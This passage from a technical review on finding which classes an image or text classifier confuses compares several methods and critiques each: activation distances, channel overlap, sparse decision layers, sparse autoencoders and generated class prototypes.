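On COCO, the network confused all 31 of the closest class pairs. This is the best evidence for the method, but the test was partly circular. When the network wrongly reports a mouse beside a keyboard, DeepInspect includes the photograph in the lists for both classes, which reduces the distance between them. The errors that the distance is meant to predict therefore also affect the distance. The effect should be weaker on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where each image has one predicted label and so enters only one list.

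The team also made a first attempt to repair the confusions. They downloaded 105 photographs that showed objects from the confused COCO pairs on their own, added them to the training data, and retrained the network. The confusion rate for baseball bats and gloves fell from 0.23 to 0.16, and for refrigerators and ovens from 0.14 to 0.10.

Distances among three classes can explain some errors that involve only two of the labels. One network often labelled a man holding a baby as a woman. Tian and colleagues found that "baby" lay much closer to "woman" than to "man", and defined a measure of this imbalance:

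bias(a, b, c) = |d(c, a) − d(c, b)| / [d(c, a) + d(c, b)]

If "baby" were 2 units from "woman" and 6 from "man", the bias would be 4/8, or 0.5. On COCO, the measure averaged over all third classes had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual differences in error rates.

### From eighty classes to a thousand

About 95 of every 100 pairs that DeepInspect flagged on ImageNet were false alarms. Tian's team blame the complexity of the dataset, which they think makes the network's representation of each class less accurate. But much of the drop in precision from COCO to ImageNet occurs because truly confused pairs are rarer in ImageNet. They make up about 1.3 per cent of its pairs, or roughly 6,500, against 5.6 per cent of COCO's. DeepInspect's cut-off flagged nearly 74,000 pairs on ImageNet, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 0.088.

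Recall is a fairer comparison, and it fell only from 0.775 to 0.617. The closest 1 per cent of pairs contained truly confused pairs at 18 times the rate of random choice on COCO, the highest figure possible, and at more than 16 times on ImageNet. Even with ImageNet's thousand classes, distance still carried a good deal of information about confusion. But the developer had far more pairs to check, since the closest 1 per cent came to 4,995 pairs, of which 1,073 were truly confused.

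The measure of true confusion is also less reliable on ImageNet. A network that is 75 per cent accurate makes about 12,500 errors on the standard 50,000 validation images, which is too few for 6,500 pairs to have two errors each. If the team used those images, some pairs must have counted as truly confused because of a single error. Other pairs that the network does sometimes confuse would have had no errors in the sample, and DeepInspect's flags on them would not have counted as correct.

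These problems affect every method equally, so they cannot explain why the final-layer weights did better than DeepInspect among the closest pairs on ImageNet. The weight method, which the team adapted from an earlier debugging tool called MODE, measures the distance between the two classes' lists of weights, w_a and w_b. It found 1,591 truly confused pairs, compared with 1,073 for DeepInspect.

One likely reason is that the weights directly affect the decision. If the two classes' lists of weights are close together, then, apart from the biases, the margin between the classes stays small for any z of ordinary size, and a modest change in the image can reverse it. DeepInspect gives equal importance to neurons throughout the network, including those in early layers that respond to edges and textures. With a thousand classes, many differing only in detail, such neurons may outweigh the few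 that separate a violin from a cello.

Sampling error may also contribute. With 50 images of a class, DeepInspect's estimate of how often a neuron is active has a standard error of 7 percentage points if the true rate is one half, and it makes 26,560 such estimates per class. The weight method needs no new images, because the network learned its weights from the whole training set. At the looser cut-off, however, DeepInspect had slightly higher precision than the weight method on ImageNet (0.054 against 0.049) and higher recall (0.617 against 0.527). The weight method was therefore better for drawing up a short list of suspected pairs, but not for finding as many confused pairs as possible.

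### Comparing images channel by channel

DeepInspect reduces each class to a single list, which hides differences among the images in that class. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) compare individual images instead. They argue that accuracy scores and confusion matrices cannot show which correct answers the network gives with low confidence, or which classes have overlapping activation patterns.

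Their tool, also called ChannelExplorer, works on channels. A channel is a grid of activations that records where in the image the network has detected one kind of pattern. The tool reduces each grid to a single number for the strength of the response, and keeps the channels with the strongest responses to each image. It then compares two images by the Jaccard similarity of their sets of channels, S_i and S_j:

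J = |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|

If two images each have 20 strong channels and share 10 of them, their similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Whether that is high depends on what fraction of the channels the tool keeps. If it keeps a tenth, two random sets would have a similarity of about 0.05, but if it keeps half, they would reach 0.33.

In InceptionV3, an image network trained on ImageNet, the tool showed high overlap between tiger sharks and great white sharks, and between bison and oxen. It also showed that the oxen formed two clusters, one of muskoxen and one of bulls, and that a cluster within the class "tiger cat" consisted of mislabelled tigers. A class mean would hide both cases, and for the oxen it could lie between the two clusters, where there are few images.

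Some overlaps were harder to interpret. In a network that classifies photographs as genuinely sharp or artificially sharpened, orangutans overlapped with Persian cats, and coral reefs with cliffs. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues attribute this to texture, which the network needs for its task. Overlap in a hidden layer is therefore not always a fault, and some researchers have found that it can even help a network classify.

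Nine graduate students tried the tool on 25 images from five classes. All nine picked the two sharks as the most similar pair. Five said the Persian cat class varied most internally, and four said the great white shark. The trial tested whether people could read the display, not whether the network made more errors on the pairs they chose. The tool also becomes hard to use beyond about 100 images per class, so it is better for examining a suspicious pair than for searching half a million pairs.

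### Activation blueprints

A study from September 2026 applies distance measures to concepts that the network may never have learned as classes. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, average the penultimate activations of 100 images of a concept and divide by the total, so that the entries add up to one. They call the resulting list Q an activation blueprint. A new image, scaled in the same way, gives a list P. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

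KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_k P(k) ln [P(k) / Q(k)]

With two features, an image with P = (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.14 from a blueprint with Q = (0.75, 0.25). Identical lists have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two lists can change the result, so the researchers average both directions when they compare two concepts.

In two image networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, cats and dogs had more similar blueprints than cats and cars. Images were also closest to the blueprint of their own class. These results are reassuring, but the test was not demanding because the three classes are so different.

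The researchers then compared street photographs from India and Turkey. They made a blueprint from Indian roads and found that Turkish roads diverged from it more than other Indian photographs did. They suggest checking this measure before using a classifier in a new place. But the photographs came from two separate collections, so differences in cameras or image processing could have contributed to the result. The researchers also did not measure whether a classifier made more errors on the Turkish roads. When they made a blueprint from photographs of sleeping cats, standing cats fitted it almost as well, so the measure does not respond to every visible change.

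For text, they used two general language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, and divided the average distance between sentences from different classes by the average distance within a class. A ratio of 1 means sentences are no closer to their own class than to the other. With cosine distance, the ratio for computer science and Shakespeare was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT. For tweets labelled as hate speech and tweets without that label, it was 1.012 in both models. Adding an instruction to classify the tweets did not separate the two classes.

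A ratio this close to 1 can occur even when two classes are easy to tell apart, so it does not establish almost complete conflation. Suppose the classes have 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 4 on just one of them. The best classifier would misclassify only 2.3 per cent of examples. Yet the average squared distance is 2,064 between classes and 2,048 within them, a ratio of 1.008. The 1,023 features that do not distinguish the classes contribute almost all of both distances, so the one that does barely changes the ratio. Language models represent topic, tone and much else besides hatefulness, so the same thing could happen with tweets.

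Ponde's team compared the spread of the two kinds of tweet as well as their averages. They found a weak difference in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and no significant difference in BERT (p = 0.13). Other researchers use the full geometry of each class's activations to predict errors on new data. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the tweets' activations and see how well it separates the two kinds.

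The models in the study had not been trained to detect hate speech, so the results do not show that hate speech detectors confuse the two classes. People also often disagree about the label, so some of the overlap may reflect inconsistent annotation. Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive" because they used 100 examples per class and took all the tweets from one collection about the 2020 US election.

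### Whether distance adds anything to the scores

The network's scores may already contain this information. If an image lies between the malamutes and the huskies, the network will usually give both breeds a substantial probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on individual images, using the distance to the class mean with each feature scaled by its spread. Adding this distance to the network's confidence did not help detect errors. One explanation the paper offers is that a well-trained network is already confident about images near a class mean, so the two measures overlap. However, this distance ignores correlations between features, and the test did not compare pairs of classes.

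Distances between classes gave a better result in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*, by Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2026). Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. It scores how poorly each label fits the image, and uses a separate sample of labelled images to set the highest score it accepts. Small sets are more useful, so the aim is to leave out wrong labels without losing the right one.

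The researchers add a penalty for labels that the network represents as unlike its first choice, ŷ:

new score(y) = old score(y) + λ [1 − M(y, ŷ)]

M is the cosine between the mean penultimate activations of the two classes, after subtracting the average over all classes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.2 and the network's first choice is "malamute", a husky with M = 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04, while a bus with M = −0.1 receives 0.22, so the bus is more likely to drop out of the set. This helps only if the right label tends to lie close to the network's mistaken first choice, as the argument from distance predicts.

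At 95 per cent coverage, the penalty reduced the average set for a network trained on CIFAR-100 from 5.79 labels to 3.79, using a standard scoring method called RAPS. With the same method, the average on ImageNet fell from 3.27 labels to 2.55. A penalty based on CIFAR-100's official groups, such as fish and flowers, left an average of 4.52 labels, so the network's own similarities were more useful than the human categories. Random similarities made the results worse. The gain was small where the sets were already short, as with a simpler scoring method on ImageNet, where the average fell from 1.88 labels to 1.80.

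These results support the claim that networks tend to confuse classes whose activations are close, but they do not identify particular conflated pairs. Fargion and colleagues also needed labelled training images to calculate the class means, unlike DeepInspect's customer. The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all images together, not to each class. With RAPS on ImageNet, the shortfall for the worst-served class grew from 21 to 30 percentage points.

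## The case for counting and naming the features two classes share

Suppose a developer learns that piers and suspension bridges lie close together inside a network. The network may rely on the water below them, the long straight deck or the open sky, and each cause needs a different repair. Adding photographs of bridges over dry valleys would help if the cause is the water, but not if it is the deck. A distance like the one in DeepInspect, the tool by Tian and colleagues, doesn't show which cause is responsible, because it combines the differences across thousands of neurons into one number. Other researchers therefore list the individual features that both classes use and try to name the pattern that activates each one.

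Naming a shared feature also makes the diagnosis testable. If the network uses water as evidence for a pier, adding water to other pictures should change some of their labels.

### The strongest features of each class

The simplest method needs only averages. Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data*, run the training images through the network, average each penultimate feature over the images in a class, and keep the K features with the highest averages. The overlap between two classes is the number of features on both lists:

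overlap(a, b) = |T_a ∩ T_b|

T_a is the set of the K strongest features for class a. The researchers used K = 10 in a network with 64 features in its penultimate layer. They trained the network on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which planes were the most common class and trucks were the rarest, with a hundredth as many images as planes.

Trucks shared five of their ten strongest features with cars but only two with planes. Two lists of ten features drawn at random from 64 would share 1.6 on average, so the overlap with planes is about what chance would produce. Random lists would share five or more about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the overlap with cars is unusual.

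The network most often mixed up trucks with cars and planes. Dablain and colleagues suspected that shared features caused the errors with cars, while the large number of plane images caused the errors with planes. They retrained the network with LDAM, a method that compensates for unequal class sizes. The errors involving planes fell, those involving cars hardly changed, and trucks and cars still had five features in common. This is a good argument for looking at features, because they suggested different remedies for two problems that looked similar in the confusion matrix. However, it is only one example, with one rare class.

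A feature can be among the strongest for a class without being distinctive. Trucks shared five features with cars and two with planes, but both of those two were among the five, so only the other three might explain why trucks resemble cars more than planes. The method also ignores the decision layer's weights, so a feature that responds strongly to both classes counts as shared even though it may be evidence for one and against the other. Dablain's team relied on earlier research that found a feature's strength matters more than its weight.

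### A decision layer small enough to read

The weights are a more direct guide to what the classifier uses, but an ordinary decision layer has too many. For ImageNet, a layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million weights. Ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so every class uses nearly every feature and, by a simple count, every pair of classes shares almost all of them.

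Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They fitted the new weights with the elastic net, a statistical method that minimises the following sum:

prediction error + λ Σ [α|w| + (1 − α)w²/2]

The sum runs over all the weights w. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, a number between 0 and 1, divides it between two parts. The first part, |w|, produces the zeros because it grows at the same rate however small the weight is. Suppose that raising a weight from zero would reduce the prediction error at a rate of 0.02 per unit. If λα is 0.03, the penalty would rise faster than the error would fall, so the weight stays at zero. The squared part barely grows near zero, so on its own it would shrink the weights without making them zero. It helps when several features respond to the same thing, because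 it tends to spread the weight among them instead of putting it all on one chosen arbitrarily.

The team fitted a series of layers, from one that used no features to one that used nearly all of them. They chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. For ImageNet, reaching that accuracy took 20 to 30 features per class, few enough for a person to inspect.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, each layer could use only its most heavily weighted features, ten per class for the images and five for the comments. The "robust" network had extra training to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, which also makes its features easier to visualise. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

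| Task | Original layer | Sparse layer | Original, heaviest only | Sparse, heaviest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 61.2 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| Places-10 | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |

The sparse layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on ImageNet, but by about six on Places-10. The last two columns show why reading off the largest weights of an ordinary layer isn't enough. On the toxic comments, the five features with the largest weights in the original layer gave only 55.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

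Places-10 is an exception, since the original layer did as well with ten features as with all of them. But it also reached 81.2 per cent without those ten, so many of the network's features evidently carry much the same information, which matters when counting them.

People also understood the sparse layer better. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five features that the robust network used for an unnamed class. The workers then picked which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the original. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

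### Shared features and confused classes

Because the lists are so short, a feature shared by two classes is informative. For each pair of classes, Wong's team counted the features that both classes used in the sparse layer and compared the count with the higher of the pair's two error rates. Pairs that shared more features tended to be confused more often, and the correlation was statistically significant. But with ImageNet's 499,500 pairs, a correlation of only 0.003 would pass the usual 5 per cent test if the pairs were independent, so the count could still predict individual confusions poorly.

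The team chose "pier" and "suspension bridge" as its example. The robust network, with a sparse layer, confused them 16 per cent of the time in one direction and 24 per cent in the other. The layer used about 39 features per class, and at least five were the same for both. The chance that two random lists of that length would share five or more is below one in a thousand. Wong and colleagues displayed each shared feature as a generated image that activates it strongly and as the parts of real photographs that do so. A developer can look through these for the common pattern.

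The researchers also tested whether people can name shared features. They drew 1,000 class pairs at random from those that shared a feature with a substantial weight for both classes. For each pair, crowd workers saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most strongly. Using two classes was important because images from one class can have several things in common. Three photographs of piers may all show water, planks and railings, though perhaps only one of these activates the feature. If three photographs of another class activate it too, the workers can rule out anything those photographs don't show.

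The workers said whether the six images shared a pattern and, if so, described it in a few words. They also judged, for each class separately, whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. They found a common pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse layer than with the original one, and most often named patterns of colour and shape. Patterns in the surroundings may be shortcuts, although a study of shared features will miss any shortcut that only one class uses.

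### Changing the features to test their effect

Naming a pattern does not prove that it affects the label, so Wong and colleagues also intervened. When the sparse model gave an image the label p instead of the right label l, they scored each feature k by how much it favoured the wrong class:

γ_k = (w_p,k − w_l,k) z_k

A feature's score is its term in the margin between the two classes. Setting only the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected over 30 per cent of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. For the robust network, it corrected 26 per cent, or 5,673 errors.

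These results support inspecting individual features but not counting shared ones, because the formula selects the feature on which the two classes differ most. For example, the invented classifier gave a picture of a cap and a face 3 points for "mortarboard" and 4 for "academic gown". The face has a γ of 2 and the cap has a γ of −1, so the test identifies the face as the cause of the error, and removing it corrects the label. The cap is the only feature that both classes use, and removing it would make the error worse, leaving 0 points for "mortarboard" and 2 for "academic gown".

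The team next tested whether people could see the blamed feature in the image. They took 1,330 of the robust network's 5,673 correctable errors and showed crowd workers each photograph with two generated images. One represented the feature that most favoured the right class, and the other represented either the blamed feature or a random one. The workers, who did not know the labels, found the blamed feature in 71 per cent of the photographs and the random one in 17 per cent. In 60 per cent of cases, they judged the blamed feature a better match for the photograph than the feature for the right class.

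A developer could use such a result directly. In one error, the network failed to recognise maracas without red tips, and the team suggested adding pictures of such maracas to the training data. But the 71 per cent applies only to errors that a single ablation could correct. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a single, visible feature explains about 18 per cent of the robust network's errors.

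The last test on photographs changed the images instead of the features. The crowd workers had identified a chain-link fence as part of the surroundings of "ballplayer", and water as part of those of "snorkel". Wong and colleagues found pictures of both patterns online and blended them into the backgrounds of other photographs. According to *Debuggable Deep Networks*, the team's blog post about the work, adding the fence to pictures that the sparse model had correctly labelled "basketball" and "racket" consistently changed its answer to "ballplayer", and adding water to images changed its answer to "snorkel". This is stronger evidence than the ablation, because the change could occur in a real photograph.

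### A replacement for the original model

All these findings are about a model with a new decision layer, so a developer who has to approve the original classifier needs to know how many of them also apply to it. The fence and the water changed the original layer's answers only "in some cases".

Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to a language model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without treating the names of religions or nationalities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer's features showed that this training had overcorrected, so that the model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. When "christianity" was added to the end of toxic comments, the model with the sparse layer called them harmless 74 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the original model. The sparse layer had therefore exposed a real fault in the original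 model, but exaggerated its effect.

Whether a finding about the sparse model carries over to the original depends partly on where the conflation occurs. Both models have the same features, so they share any conflation in the features. But they weigh the features differently, so the original layer may use a weak but reliable difference between piers and bridges that the sparse layer left out to reduce the number of weights.

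The sparse layer can also hide overlap. Suppose a network has two features that respond to wheels. A sparse layer might use the first for buses and the second for lorries. The count of shared features would then be zero, even though both classes depend on wheels. The squared part of the penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Places-10 result, where the network did almost as well without its ten heaviest features, suggests that such duplicates are common.

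### Neurons with several meanings

Counting shared features works best if each feature stands for one pattern, but a feature often stands for several. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more patterns to represent than neurons, so it represents each pattern as a direction involving several neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must represent three patterns. Fur produces the activations (1, 0), wheels produce (0, 1), and ice produces (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two patterns. If one class depends on fur and another on ice, counting shared neurons will include the first neuron, although the classes have no visible pattern in common. The three patterns can still be told apart by the direction of their activations, as long as fur and wheels rarely appear together. When they do, the activations are (1, 1), which is the same direction as ice.

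Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such mixtures in a network that recognises scenes. For each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, they marked where the neuron responded most strongly in a set of photographs whose contents people had already labelled. They then searched for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that most closely matched the marked areas.

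Combinations of labels described neurons better than single labels did. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average match, measured by Jaccard similarity, rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Even the longer formulas left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

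Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of things, while the other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. One neuron that contributed strongly to the label "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Someone who looked only at photographs of clean rooms would not have found the neuron's response to igloos.

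The same picture did not fool three other networks trained on the same scenes, so a list of shared neurons may apply only to the network it came from. Other mistakes were more general. One neuron that supported the label "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue, and colouring the water blue changed the predicted label to "grotto" in many of the networks. Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the training photographs.

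The choice of names can create or hide a mixture. One neuron matched the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for that pattern, so the formula looks like a jumble. Names that are too coarse cause the opposite problem. When each neuron was given only one label, 15 neurons were called "pool table", and only 42 per cent of the labels belonged to a single neuron. With formulas of up to three labels, 97 per cent did. Comparing classes by the names of their features would therefore show much more sharing with the short names than with the longer ones.

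### Separating the meanings with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small second network that takes an activation list z and rewrites it as a much longer list a, in which only a few entries are active. It then tries to rebuild z from them:

a = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W terms are tables of weights, the b terms are biases, and ẑ is the rebuilt version of z. A common version trains the autoencoder to make the following sum small:

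‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list. The second is the same kind of penalty that produced the zeros in the sparse decision layer, but it applies to the activations instead of the weights. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could assign one each to fur, wheels and ice. Two classes would then share a feature only if they had one of these patterns in common.

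In practice, a single feature can respond to several parts of an object. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92 per cent accuracy. The network divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and produces 768 activations for each cell, which a sparse autoencoder rewrote as 8,192 features. Sharma inspected the 100 features with the strongest responses and picked eight that looked easy to interpret. None of the eight responded to only one part of an aircraft. For example, the feature for the Boeing 737's rear landing gear also responded to engines.

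Three of the eight features each seemed to belong to a single family of aircraft, because that family supplied all 50 of the feature's strongest responses. This is weak evidence that no other family shares the feature. The test photographs contained about 49,000 grid cells, so the 50 strongest responses come from only 0.1 per cent of them, and the feature may respond more weakly to many other aircraft.

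Sharma also tested whether the features affected the label. Blurring the part of the photograph where a feature responded, along with the cells around it, changed the predicted family in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random region of the same size. But setting the feature itself to zero everywhere in the grid never changed the prediction, and it reduced the margin by 0.11 on average, compared with 4.9 for the blurring. The blur removes every feature in up to nine cells, and the prediction evidently depended on many of them together.

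This seems to contradict Wong and colleagues, who corrected a quarter or more of the errors with a single ablation, but the two tests were very different. Wong's team forced the decision layer to depend on a few features, then examined errors and chose the feature most responsible for each. Sharma left the decision layer alone and used the photographs that most strongly activated a chosen feature. The network probably classified most of these with a comfortable margin. Sharma's result is the better guide to ordinary networks, where a single shared feature may have little influence on the label. However, it comes from one network and eight hand-picked features, and removing groups of related features might have had a larger effect.

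### Whether the lists hold on new images

To compare classes, an investigator needs a table of which features go with which classes, and the table should stay the same when the images change. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, tested this with autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs. They measured the link between feature i and class c by comparing how often the feature is active for that class with how often it is active overall:

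PMI(i, c) = ln [P(i active | c) / P(i active)]

If a feature is active for 30 per cent of malamute images and 2 per cent of all images, its value for that class is ln(30/2), or about 2.7. Two classes share a feature if both have a high value for it. For each feature, the researchers listed the most strongly linked classes, once from the training images and once from the validation images, and scored how well the two lists agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

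The first four autoencoders in the next table are ordinary and differ in how they limit the number of active features. The second column shows how much of the variation in CLIP's activations each one reconstructs.

| Autoencoder | Variation rebuilt | Agreement between lists |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 97.0% | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.35 |
| JumpReLU | 98.6% | 0.46 |
| Standard | 89.9% | 0.68 |
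| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 0.85 |

With TopK, most of the classes linked to a feature in the training images were not linked to it in the validation images, so a count of shared features based on these links would be unreliable. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error. In most of these autoencoders, about 380 of the 16,384 features were active for each image, so a typical feature would be active for about one of the 50 validation images in a class.

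The last two rows are versions of the team's own method, which uses the class labels during training. Each feature can be linked to a limited number of classes, averaging 40 out of 1,000, and the training encourages the autoencoder to represent an image with features linked to its class. Some features end up linked to one class and others to many. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the agreement fell to 0.01, so the method's high scores depend on real differences between the classes.

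ClasSAE's tables are stable enough to compare classes, but its use of labels can hide conflation. The training pushes the autoencoder to separate the classes, so it may find a difference between mortarboards and gowns that is present in the activations but that the classifier ignores. The two feature lists would then have little in common, even though the classifier still confuses the classes. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't have this bias, but its lists are less reliable. Stępień and colleagues also cite earlier research in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

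### Features that work in combination

A count treats each feature separately, but several features together can identify a class that none of them identifies alone. Suppose malamutes activate features 1 and 2, huskies activate 1 and 3, and wolves activate 2 and 3. Any two of these classes share one feature, yet each class has a unique combination.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a combination of features can match a class better than any single feature does. They trained autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes and scored how well the images that activated a feature matched the images of a class, with 1 for a perfect match. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder scored 0.45, while the images that activated five features at once scored 0.77. A feature that responds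 to several classes can therefore help to tell them apart, by ruling out classes that the other features respond to.

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. On this view, a feature's meaning is mixed only relative to the words people use, and the neuron that responds to vertical rails is no more mixed than one that responds to dogs. The approach also gives a stricter test than counting shared features. The test takes all the features that are active for every example of a class and finds all the inputs that activate every one of those features. If two classes lead to the same set of inputs, the autoencoder's features do not separate them, and the researchers call the classes merged.

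They applied this test to artificial data made of partly overlapping clusters, and the result depended heavily on the autoencoder's settings. With about two active features per input, one type of autoencoder merged 59 per cent of the concepts and another merged 76 per cent. With about 64, roughly three quarters of the concepts in both types had a set of inputs that contained no other whole concept. An investigator who tried only one setting could therefore mistake a limitation of the autoencoder for conflation in the classifier.

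## The case for generating an image of what each class looks like to the model

If no mortarboard in a test set has a face beneath it, the test set cannot reveal the errors that faces cause, and a developer who does not suspect faces has no reason to add photographs of people wearing mortarboards. Some researchers therefore use the classifier to generate, for each class, an image that scores as highly as possible for that class. Leap Laboratories, where Tagade and Rumbelow developed one of these methods, argues for it because test data may not cover every way a model can fail.

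Photographs are also hard to interpret because they show things that usually occur together. Nearly every picture of an academic gown includes a face, so looking through them will not show whether the classifier uses the face. A program that builds an image from nothing should add a face only if the face raises the score. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as the main reason to generate images instead of searching a dataset for strong examples.

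### How feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, such as a neuron, a channel or the score for a class. The program usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂score(c)/∂x

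Here x is the image, c is the class and η is the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the images.

In the invented classifier from the first section, the score for "academic gown" is 2 × cap + 2 × face + 3 × gown. If each feature can range from 0 to 1, the procedure raises all three to 1, for a score of 7. The score for "mortarboard" is 3 × cap, so the procedure raises the cap and leaves the face and gown at their starting values. If those values are zero, both images contain a cap, but only the "academic gown" image contains a face. A developer who compared the two images could guess that adding a face to a picture of a mortarboard would push the classifier towards "academic gown".

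If the program maximised the probability of "academic gown" instead of its score, the image would show a gown and a face but no cap, which is the feature the classes share. A cap adds 3 points to "mortarboard" and only 2 to "academic gown", so removing it makes "academic gown" more probable. Olah and colleagues usually maximise scores because the images look better. They suggest that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

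Without further constraints, the procedure produces mostly noise, with fine patterns that activate the network strongly but do not occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random during the optimisation, so that a pattern has to activate the network despite these changes. A third is to use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the second model.

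A single image can also be incomplete. A dog classifier should recognise both a close-up of a face and a whole dog from the side, but the optimisation may produce only one of them. The researchers therefore generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. A developer who had seen only a cat would have missed the connection with cars.

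### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed their method, Prototype Generation, to produce images that affect a network much as photographs do. It first adjusts a random image until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability, so that the starting point does not favour any of them. It then changes the pixels to minimise this sum:

−score(c) + λ × (differences between neighbouring pixels)

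λ sets the strength of the penalty. During the 512 steps, the program also rescales the image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width or height. Earlier software, called Lucent, represented the image as a combination of waves instead of separate pixels. Tagade and Rumbelow found that this made the results less representative of the class.

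To check the prototypes, they compared each prototype's activations in every layer with the average activations for 100 photographs of the same class. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same order from strongest to weakest and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives averages over all layers and 11 classes for two networks trained on ImageNet.

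| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The new method did much better than Lucent. For the Alaskan malamute in ResNet-18, the new method's similarity was 0.53. Lucent's was 0.22, well below the average for photographs of the wrong class.

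But a prototype can have a similarity above 0.50 without being more natural than a photograph. Every photograph has its own background and lighting, and averaging 100 of them removes most of that detail, so a generated image without such details can be closer to the average than a real photograph is. Tagade and Rumbelow also used this similarity to choose the random transformations, trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, but tuning on this measure still gave the method an advantage on it.

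### Entanglement and feature isolation

Leap built prototypes into a commercial tool and added a way to compare classes. The company uses "entanglement" to mean the features that other classes share with a given class's prototype. It is a form of class overlap, measured on a generated image. In an animal classifier, for example, the prototype for "cat" would probably be entangled with "dog", because fur is a feature of both classes.

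Leap's definition is verbal, but a simple way to quantify it could be to run a class's prototype through the classifier and read the scores of the other classes. In the invented classifier, the gown's prototype scores 7 for its own class and 3 for "mortarboard". The mortarboard's prototype scores 3 for its own class and 2 for "academic gown". As a fraction of the prototype's score for its own class, the overlap would look larger for the mortarboard (two thirds) than for the gown (three sevenths), though both figures come from the same cap.

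The tool's other addition, feature isolation, marks the parts of the prototype that count towards each entangled class. It adjusts a mask over the image step by step, for up to three classes by default. On the gown's prototype, the mask for "mortarboard" should cover the cap. A developer can also apply feature isolation to an ordinary photograph. In *ML Interpretability*, a video lecture that Leap sponsored, the lecturer runs a food classifier on a picture of frozen yogurt with berries. The classifier gives a small probability to "waffle", and the mask for that class marks the berries. The lecturer suggests that the waffles in the training pictures probably had berries on top.

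Leap does not treat all entanglement as a fault. The lecturer would expect it between ice cream and frozen yogurt, but not between cheesecake and dogs. According to Leap, entanglement can be a strong clue to the errors a classifier will make in use, especially when it is unexpected. This is plausible, because if a classifier uses the same features for cheesecakes and dogs, an image dominated by those features could receive either label, and few developers would think to test for that.

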